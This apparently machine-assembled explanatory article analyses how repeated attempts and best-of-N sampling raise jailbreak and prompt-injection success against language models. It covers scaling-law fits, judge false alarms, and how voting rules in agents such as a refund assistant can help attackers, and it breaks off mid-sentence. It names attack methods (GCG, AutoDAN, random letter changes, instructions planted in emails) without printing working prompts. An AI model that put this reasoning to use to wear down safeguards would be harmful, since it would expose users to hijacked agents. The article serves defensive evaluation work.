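# How retries, resampling and best-of-N sampling raise attacker success against AI models

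## Why a second try helps both the user and the attacker

A large language model can give a different reply each time it receives the same request. Developers who build products on these models therefore have their software resend a request when the reply is wrong or unusable. People who want a model to do something its makers forbid can do the same. A model that refuses a dangerous request ninety-nine times may comply on the hundredth, and the attacker needs only that one reply. Researchers measure how quickly success grows with the number of tries, for both ordinary users and attackers, and which safeguards still hold against someone who keeps trying.

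### Where the variation comes from

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then uses these probabilities to pick the next token, usually by a random draw, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens.

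Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate the effect of temperature on a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the customer's order 63.7% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. The chance of a denial falls to about 0.08% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2. The agent's scores for the four moves stay the same, so the temperature setting alone makes a denial about a hundred times more likely at 2 than at 0.5.

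Replies to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where the decoder takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

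The cause is rounding. Computers round off when they add numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap two tokens whose scores nearly tie. The result is effectively random for users because they cannot see or control how busy the server is, although the process is not random in the strict sense.

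A small difference of this kind can grow in an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run ended in a broken patch, and the second fixed the bug.

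Operators can remove some of this variation. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. Repeatable output would not stop a persistent attacker, who could still change the wording of the request. Best-of-N jailbreaking does this by sending many randomly altered versions of a forbidden request.

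### Retries, faults and attacks

An attempt is one input to the model and one output from it. A retry is another attempt that the system makes automatically after an error, a refusal or a failed check. For example, if a booking assistant returns a date in the wrong format, the software prompts it again. Resampling draws another output for the same input. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest.

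The case for retries is strong when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step job without error only 12% of the time. If it can try each step up to three times, it finishes 98% of the time, according to the formula in *Grounded Scaling* (2026). That figure assumes that failed steps can be detected, which is often the hard part. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, would limit this argument to simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop.

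Retrying helps with benign faults, which are errors that nobody causes on purpose. If a network connection times out or the model samples an unlucky token, the next attempt will probably go better. An adversarial fault is an error that someone causes on purpose and can try to cause again. Suppose a supplier plants text in an invoice to make an accounting agent misread the total. If the agent retries, it reads the same text again, which gives the supplier another chance.

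Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a line on a web page telling a shopping assistant to praise one product. If the injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task, this is called agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a test in which planted text instructs an agent to email a user's files to a stranger.

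Researchers score attacks by the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests and gets at least one harmful answer to 20 of them, ASR@10 is 40%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out, and ASR@N is the same whether the attempts run one after another or all at once.

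The choice of N, the number of responses sampled per request, can change the verdict on a model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, one judge, itself a language model, rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it counted successes on half the requests. A cruder judge, which only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, counted successes on all of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Part of any rise with N may therefore come from the judge, because more attempts give it more chances to count a false success as well as a real one.

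### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that a single attempt on a given target succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this expression once and applies it both to models solving mathematics problems and to attackers jailbreaking models. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the success is desirable.

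If a user's task succeeds 70% of the time, three tries give at least one success 97.3% of the time, because the probability of three failures in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Most of the gain comes from the second try, which raises the chance of success from 70% to 91%. The third adds about six points.

If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. While this probability is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of tries. It reaches 50% at 69 tries, 63.4% at 100 and 95% at 299. If a defence cuts the success rate per try from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries to reach the same probability. That matters a great deal if each try costs money or risks detection, but little if a script can send thousands overnight.

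### One success or every success

Coding benchmarks use pass@k for the probability of at least one success in k tries. Pass^k is the probability that all k tries succeed, which is p^k if the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Both measures equal p when k is 1, and the gap between them widens quickly after that. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. It succeeds on all three of three tries only 42% of the time, but its chance of at least one success in three is above 98%.

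The right metric for a user depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer whose tests reject bad code can generate ten versions and keep one that passes, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a fair measure of how useful the tool is. A customer who asks an airline's assistant about a refund sees only one answer, and the airline needs that answer to be right for every customer, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the better measure. Brooker complains that pass@k can make almost anything look good. The chance of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die is 5%, but its pass@100 is 99.4%.

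Most attackers care about the chance of at least one success, because failed attempts usually do them little harm and one harmful answer or one stolen file may be all they want. But an attacker who gets a single shot at a target, or who wants to sell a method that works on demand, needs consistency, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. The 1% attack would almost never meet that standard over two tries, even though it is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 100.

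The defender needs every attack to fail, so the defender's measure is pass^k, with "success" meaning a refusal or a block. To keep the chance of any breach below 5% over 100 attempts, a model must resist each attempt about 99.95% of the time. A model that refuses 99% of the time does very well in a test with one attempt per request, but it has only a 37% chance of resisting all 100 attempts.

### Two assumptions that real data break

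The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and applying a single average p to a whole set of targets also assumes that p is the same for each target. Some papers state the independence assumption explicitly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats calls to a model as independent draws from a fixed distribution, provided each call starts with a fresh context (the text the model receives as input). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists independent, identically distributed trials among its assumptions for interpreting pass@k and pass^k.

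Tries are most obviously not independent when a retry keeps the failed attempt in the context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, looks at a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries, whereas the formula gives 98.6% for three. Yang argues that the agent's earlier mistakes contaminate its later attempts. Yang's model fits the result almost exactly, but a close fit was guaranteed because the model has one adjustable rate for the later attempts and one figure to match. The same paper reports agents that started afresh each time and fell even further short of the formula, which Yang attributes to some tasks being harder than others. Unequal difficulty could also explain much of the first agent's shortfall.

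Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. Someone who reads each refusal and rewords the request may have a better chance on the fifth attempt than on the first. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such adaptive attacks.

Assuming that every task has the same p causes a more visible error. If an agent always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that it will solve 97% of tasks within five tries. It will actually solve 50%, however many times it tries. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and the formula's prediction.

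| Agent and test | One try | Tries allowed | At least one success, by formula | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 coding requests (Cuadron and Gupta) | 66.7% | 8 | 99.98% | 83.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 63.5% | 5 | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 34.4% | 5 | 87.9% | 52.9% |
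| USEagent, fresh start each time (Yang) | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |

The first row comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), who gave ten current models eight independent attempts at each of 280 chains of software changes. The same chains tended to defeat every model. On the first attempt, 16% of chains defeated all ten models and another 16% defeated none. If the models' results were independent, we would expect fewer than one such chain.

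Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect on the share of tasks solved on every try, raising it above what the formula predicts. DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of its tasks on all five tries, while the formula gives 0.5%. An agent with a middling average is therefore more reliable on its easy tasks, and less likely to solve its hard ones, than the average suggests. If attacks follow the same pattern, some forbidden requests would get through almost every time, while others would take very many tries.

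It is hard to establish whether those other requests would always fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows for reasoning steps that if p is above zero, the chance of failing every time approaches zero as tries accumulate, and only cases where p is exactly zero keep failing forever. A finite test cannot distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. A request that fails 100 times may have a p of zero or a p of one in 10,000, and in the second case an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

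## Why attack success often follows a power law

The chance that N independent attempts against a single target all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially with N, so the same number of further attempts halves it no matter how many the attacker has already made.

The average failure rate across many targets falls far more slowly than the rate for a single target. On the curves researchers have fitted to jailbreak data, halving the remaining failures takes roughly four to fifteen times as many attempts, and the next halving multiplies the total again. The decline is slower because the average combines easy and hard targets.

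### A mixture of easy and hard requests

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy requests, with p = 0.1, and hard requests, with p = 0.001. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on almost every easy request, because 0.9^100 is about 0.00003, but on only 9.5% of the hard ones, because 0.999^100 is 0.905. ASR@100 is the average of the two groups' success rates, 54.8%.

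The average p in this test is 0.0505. Anyone who puts that number into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gets 99.4%.

| Attempts per request | Easy requests broken | Hard requests broken | All requests broken (ASR@N) | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 81.6% | over 99.9% |

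The attacker would actually need about 4,500 attempts per request to reach a 99.4% success rate. Nearly all of those attempts would go to hard requests, because attacks on the easy ones would already have succeeded.

The general rule is to work out the chance of failure for each target separately and then take the average:

failure at N = E[(1 − p)^N],

where E stands for the average over targets. ASR@N is 1 minus this. The shortcut takes the average of p before raising to the power N, and this can only overstate the attacker's success. The reason is that (1 − p)^N, drawn as a function of p, is a curve that bends upwards, and for such a curve the average of the values is never below the value at the average.

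With more than two groups, the curve becomes smoother. For example, half of all requests might have a p of about 0.1, a quarter a p of about 0.01, an eighth a p of about 0.001, and so on. Once N is a few times larger than 1/p, attacks have succeeded on nearly all the requests in a group. Each tenfold increase in N therefore adds roughly one more group to the successes and halves the share of requests that still resist. That share is roughly proportional to N^(−0.3), because 10^(−0.3) is about one half. This is a power law, because multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the share by a fixed factor. It appears as a straight line on a log-log plot.

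### Deriving the law

The same argument works for a continuous spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues and, a year later, Feng and colleagues, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, both derived the law from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

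A smaller α means more targets have a p close to 0, and a smaller β means more have a p close to 1. B(α, β) is the integral of p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) from 0 to 1, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1.

To get the failure share, multiply this density by (1 − p)^N and integrate over p. The multiplication changes only one thing, the exponent of (1 − p), which rises from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The integral is therefore another B:

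failure at N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

B(α, β) equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that are not whole. After substituting this and cancelling Γ(α), we have

failure at N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

The left-hand bracket does not depend on N, so call it C. The right-hand bracket gets closer and closer to N^(−α) as N grows. For large N, then,

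failure at N ≈ C × N^(−α).

If α and β are both 1, every value of p is equally common and the failure share is exactly 1/(N + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, the failure share is still 8.8% after 100 attempts, and halving it takes four times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues usually found α below 1 and β below 2 in the combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. In that range, the approximation is off by no more than about one percentage point after 20 or more attempts.

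At large N, almost all the failures come from the hardest targets, those whose p is around 1/N or lower. A target survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) for small p, so its survival depends on how p compares with 1/N. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that a target has survived is 0.004% if its p is 1%, 37% if its p is 0.1%, and 90% if its p is 0.01%. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of targets with p below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α, which gives the power law again without using gamma functions.

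Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the Beta distribution is not essential. A power law with exponent b appears whenever the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The rest of the distribution can have any shape. If all requests share the same p, the distribution has no such tail, and the average falls exponentially, as it does for a single request.

### The curve fitted to jailbreak data

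Hughes and colleagues, who introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024, had found a similar curve by experiment, before anyone had derived it. They fitted

−log ASR@N = a × N^(−b).

When ASR is close to 1, −log ASR is almost the same as the failure share, 1 − ASR. At an ASR of 90%, the two are 0.105 and 0.1. Feng and colleagues point out that in this range b corresponds to α, and a to C. The match is poor when attacks rarely succeed. At an ASR of 10%, −log ASR is 2.3 while the failure share is 0.9, so a straight line on Hughes's plot at small N does not show that the failure share follows a power law there.

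Schaeffer and colleagues list fitted values of b for text attacks that range from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, both now old models. To halve −log ASR, an attacker needs about 15 times as many attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many on GPT-4o mini.

Because of the exponent, the best attack on the first attempt may not be the best attack overall. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini: ADV-LLM, in which a specially trained model writes text to add to the request, and random changes to the request's letters. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts they had broken 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM 75.2%. (Feng and colleagues remark elsewhere that a small α makes risk grow rapidly. Their own formula implies the opposite, since N^(−α) falls slowly when α is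 small.)

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence that a spread of difficulty causes the power law comes from reanalysing Hughes's data on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They found that failures fell exponentially on each request while the average followed a power law. The finding about single requests is weak evidence, however, because it is nearly automatic. Their estimator uses only the number of attempts and successes for each request, and it produces an almost exponential curve whatever happened during the run.

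The distribution of p across requests is better evidence. For most of the models, it had a tail of very hard requests with roughly the shape that the theory requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded on every request within the budget of 10,000 attempts. Its distribution had no heavy tail of hard requests, and its −log ASR fell faster than any power law. The explanation therefore fits this exception as well as the models that follow a power law. The estimates of p are rough, though, because Hughes's team stopped attacking a request after the first success.

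None of this explains why the tail should have the right shape. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in data that follow a neat law. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects which requests were chosen. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted numbers apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and could change if any of these did.

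Some requests might also have p = 0, for example because a filter always catches them. If these make up a share π of the list, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. This plateau looks much like a power law with a small exponent until N is very large.

### Strong attacks and a floor under p

The power law requires some targets to have a p arbitrarily close to zero. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) study the case where an attack is so strong that no such targets are left.

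Suppose that p is at least m for every target, where m is above zero. Write each target's chance of surviving one attempt as

1 − p = (1 − m) × (1 − ε),

where ε is zero for a target at the floor and larger for easier ones. When we raise this to the power N and average over targets, (1 − m)^N is the same for all of them and comes out in front. What remains is the average of (1 − ε)^N, which is the earlier problem with ε in place of p. If the share of targets close to the floor follows a power of ε, with exponent ν, then

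failure at N ≈ C × (1 − m)^N × N^(−ν).

Halder and colleagues write the exponential factor as e^(−μN), with μ = −log(1 − m). If the floor m is zero, μ is also zero and only the power law remains. Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out one example, in which p is spread evenly between a floor and some higher value and the failure share falls as an exponential times 1/N.

The exponential factor is easy to miss in a small test. If m is 0.1%, the factor equals 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. The data would look like a power law for the first few hundred attempts and then fall faster than one. Halder and colleagues call this a polynomial–exponential crossover.

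Halder and colleagues looked for it with two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses access to a model's internals to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN searches for readable text that does the same. Both are jailbreaks in the sense used above, because the attacker adds the text to their own request, though the paper's term is "prompt injection". The researchers then drew many outputs and used another model, Mistral-7B, to judge whether any of them was unsafe.

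The Llama and OLMo models that Halder and colleagues tested followed a power law without the added text, but failures fell faster with it. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly the same pattern in models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on both HarmBench and AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. The pattern did not hold for every model. Under attack, the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law, but a much stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

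They also give a theory of why a floor might appear, borrowed from the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets with many stable states). In this theory, a model's possible outputs form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the attacker's text acts like a magnetic field that pulls outputs towards the unsafe clusters. A short added text acts as a weak field, which leaves some requests almost perfectly safe and preserves the power law. A long one acts as a strong field and gives every request some minimum chance of an unsafe output. The calculation applies to a simplified language with only two tokens. It shows that one mechanism can produce both regimes, but not that it does so in Llama.

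### Biroli's barrier model

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. It first separates two budgets that most work on best-of-N jailbreaking treats as one: the number of altered versions of a request (N) and the number of outputs, or completions, drawn from each version (M). The attacker makes N × M attempts in total.

The split matters because all the completions of one altered version share its luck. Suppose that half of the possible alterations of some request give p = 0.2 and the other half give p = 0. An attacker who makes ten altered versions and draws one completion from each has a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker who makes one altered version and draws ten completions from it has only a 45% chance, because half the time the version was hopeless from the start. In general,

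ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of 1 − [average over alterations of (1 − p)^M]^N.

If every attempt costs the same, it is therefore best to use each altered version once. But further completions of a version can cost less because the computer has already processed the input, so a few completions per version may then be a better use of the budget.

Biroli's model of p comes from physics too. It treats an unsafe output as the crossing of a barrier, and the higher the barrier, the less likely the crossing:

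p = e^(−(fixed barrier) − (variable barrier)/T).

The fixed barrier stays the same for a given request, while the variable barrier changes with each alteration. T is the decoder's temperature setting. At T = 1, a fixed barrier of 2 and a variable barrier of 1 give a p of 5%. If another alteration raises the variable barrier to 4, p falls to 0.25%. Five numbers describe a model under a given kind of alteration: the average and spread of the fixed barriers, the average and spread of a number that sets how high the variable barriers tend to be, and the correlation between that number and the fixed barrier.

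A test across sampling temperatures supports the distinction between the two barriers. Biroli fitted the model to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's behaviour at temperature 1, then used it to predict Qwen's behaviour at four other temperatures. The errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a version in which temperature scaled both barriers.

The two barriers combine into one effective barrier for each request, equal to −log of its average p. In the model, effective barriers across requests follow something close to a bell curve. After N attempts, the requests that still haven't succeeded are mostly those with a barrier above log N, so each tenfold increase in N moves the cut-off the same distance along the bell curve. The tail of a bell curve thins out at an increasing rate. About 16% of it lies more than one standard deviation above the average, 2.3% more than two, and 0.13% more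 than three, so moving the cut-off from one to two standard deviations divides the tail by 7, and moving it from two to three divides it by 17. Under a power law, each step would divide it by the same number. Biroli therefore expects the exponent to drift upwards roughly in proportion to log N.

His measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 400 AdvBench requests and 10,000 altered versions of each, show such a drift. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, the exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.89 when one automatic judge, Granite Guardian, labeled the responses, and from 0.13 to 0.65 when a stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier, labeled them. Doubling the attempts removes about 20% of the surviving requests at an exponent of 0.33 and about 46% at 0.89.

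The Beta model's exponent also rises before it settles at α, so a rising exponent alone does not refute the model. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exponent is about 0.21 at four attempts and 0.37 at 40, and it stays just below 0.4 from then on. In Biroli's result, by contrast, the exponent was still rising at 3,000 attempts. His curve, fitted to 100 attempts, also predicted the results at larger N better than a Beta fit did.

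The model implies, counterintuitively, that at large N a wide spread of barriers protects better than a set of high barriers that are all about equally high, because a wide spread includes a few extremely high barriers that the attacker struggles to overcome. The drawback is that some requests have low barriers, so attacks on them succeed almost at once. Safety training seems to widen the spread. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training had an average effective barrier of 0.72 (a p of about one half) and a spread of 0.32. The trained version had an average of 4.40 (a p of about 1.2%) and a spread of 1.76.

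### Is the crossover real?

In any finite list of requests, one is the hardest to break. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average failure rate is the chance that the hardest request is still unbroken, divided by the number of requests in the list. This falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Failure in the two-group example also falls exponentially from about 100 attempts onwards, when almost only the group with p = 0.001 is left. Biroli argues that the reported crossover may be an effect of this kind, which would disappear with a long enough list.

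He checked this on his own data by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the drifting curve until its hardest request accounted for most of the remaining failures, and then the failure rate fell exponentially. This change came later in larger subsets. If the attack itself had set a minimum success probability for every request, we would expect the change to come at about the same N in large and small subsets.

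This is good evidence about Biroli's attack, but Halder and colleagues studied a different one. Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the numerical form in which the model receives a request, and one control changed the letters at random, as Hughes's team did. He says his model does not cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which build on earlier results instead of trying independent variations. The five AI models he tested were also small, with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters.

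Halder and colleagues tested larger models and stronger attacks, but their main comparison does not settle the question either. They saw the exponential drop only when they added adversarial text. We would expect this if the text creates a floor, but also if the drop comes from having a finite list of requests. Strong adversarial text makes every request easier, including the hardest one, so the hardest request takes over at a smaller N, where the experiment can detect it. The contrast between Llama-3.2-3B and the stronger model has the same two explanations.

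Judge errors can also change the shape of the curve. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, no request can have a measured p below 1%, and the curve will turn exponential after about 100 attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Something like this happened in Biroli's data on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the completions, while the HarmBench classifier flagged only 0.3%. When Biroli labelled a sample of 500 completions by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, he agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. On the 20 hardest requests, he was able to classify 97 of the completions that only Granite had flagged, and found just two of them harmful.

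The hardest request dominated the results after about 110 attempts when Granite labelled the responses, but it still did not after 10,000 attempts when HarmBench did, and five requests never produced a successful attack under HarmBench's labels. The apparent floor therefore came largely from the judge. The evidence for drift in the exponent is stronger, because the drift appears with both judges. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as their judge, and its false alarms could have created a floor in the same way.

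All sides also rely on very few requests in the part of the curve that matters most. When an attack has broken 95% of a list of 159 requests, the remaining eight determine the rest of the curve. Over a limited range, a power law with a constant exponent, one with a drifting exponent, and a curve that becomes exponential only after many more attempts can all fit the same points. The table below compares three invented curves that agree at 100 attempts, where 10% of requests are still unbroken. The first has a constant exponent of 0.4. In the second, the exponent drifts from 0.4 at 100 attempts to 0.8 at 10,000. The third has the same constant exponent as the first, plus a minimum success chance of 0.1% per attempt.

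| Attempts per request | Unbroken, constant exponent | Unbroken, drifting exponent | Unbroken, constant exponent with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

After 1,000 attempts, about six, five or three of 159 requests would remain unbroken, depending on the curve, and those differences are hardly large enough to tell the curves apart. The difference is large in practice at 10,000 attempts. A developer who assumes a constant exponent would expect 16 in every 1,000 forbidden requests to remain unbroken, while the curve with a floor predicts almost none.

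An attacker's effort can also be measured by computation instead of the number of attempts. GCG uses a great deal of computation to find its string before it draws any of the outputs that count towards N, whereas random changes to letters take almost none. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four types of attack by the amount of computation each uses. A curve can have a different shape when plotted against computation, so an exponential in N for GCG and a power law in N for random changes do not show which attack needs less computation.

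Repeating Biroli's subset test with GCG and AutoDAN could settle the dispute over the crossover. If the exponential drop came later as the list grew, the finite list would be the cause. If the drop stayed at the same N, the attack would have a real floor, provided the judge's false alarms were too rare to create one.

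## When a retry or selection rule works for the attacker

The extra attempts discussed so far come from an attacker who keeps resending a request. Many products also make extra attempts automatically, under rules for retrying after a failure or choosing among several outputs. Developers usually add these rules to handle benign faults. Some of the rules also protect against attackers, but others do much of the retrying and selecting that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

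### One result from five outputs

Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads customers' emails and decides whether to approve refunds. A hostile customer plants an instruction in an email that has probability p of making the assistant wrongly approve a refund each time it reads the email. To be safe, the shop has the assistant read every email five times.

The shop now needs a selection rule. If any one approval triggers the refund, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. If a majority must approve, the attacker needs at least three approvals out of five, which has probability

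10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If all five must approve, the probability is p⁵.

| Rule for paying the refund | p = 0.2 for every email | p = 0.6 for every email | p = 0.8 for a quarter of emails, 0 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reading | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Any of five approves | 67.2% | 99.0% | 25.0% |
| Majority of five approves | 5.8% | 68.3% | 23.6% |
| All five approve | 0.03% | 7.8% | 8.2% |

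At p = 0.2, requiring a majority of five readings cuts the attacker's success rate from 20% to 5.8%. At p = 0.6, the same rule raises it from 60% to 68.3%, because majority voting makes the likelier outcome even more likely. Adding voters strengthens both effects. With 25 readings, the attacker wins 0.04% of the time at p = 0.2 and 84.6% of the time at p = 0.6. Voting therefore gives the attacker a strong reason to improve the email. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the success rate against a single reading, but multiplies it by almost 12 against a majority of five.

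In the last column, p varies between emails. Its average is still 0.2, but the attack either works on most readings of an email or never works. The majority rule then lets through 23.6% of the attacks, more than the 20% that get through when each email is read once. Even unanimity lets through 8.2%, about 250 times what the formula gives for p = 0.2.

### Why the votes fail together

Engineers who design systems to tolerate broken or hostile parts call the worst case a Byzantine fault, in which a part can do anything, including send different answers to different recipients. If a trusted counter collects the votes, a system of 2f + 1 parts can outvote f faulty ones. If the parts have to reach agreement by exchanging ordinary messages among themselves, the classic result requires at least 3f + 1. Neither guarantee holds once more than f parts are faulty. A majority vote over five readings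 of an email can therefore survive two bad ones, but all five readings contain the same planted instruction, which could corrupt more than two.

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. In their 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, and the programs ran on a million random test cases. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

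In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

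Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. That is a good result for benign faults, which arrive more or less at random, but an attacker can choose the input. For each of the other 5,452 trios, at least one of the million inputs defeated the vote, and an attacker who finds such an input can use it every time. Testing cannot easily rule out such inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

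Language models share errors too. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

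Using better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate overall. None of these tests involved an attacker. An attacker would look for inputs on which the models fail together, so the measured correlations are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

### The price of unanimity

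Requiring unanimity gives the attacker the lowest success rate in every column of the table, but it also means fewer honest customers get their refunds approved. If each reading approves 95% of valid refunds, all five readings approve only 77% of them. At 90% per reading, the figure is 59%.

The shop could instead act only when all five readings agree, whether on approval or denial, and pass every other email to a human. An attacker could then easily disrupt the service, because at p = 0.2 a hostile email produces a split vote 67.2% of the time, and each split vote takes up someone's time.

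It would be tempting to automate that last step by reading the email again, five times, until all five readings agree. The chance that the eventual agreement is on approval is

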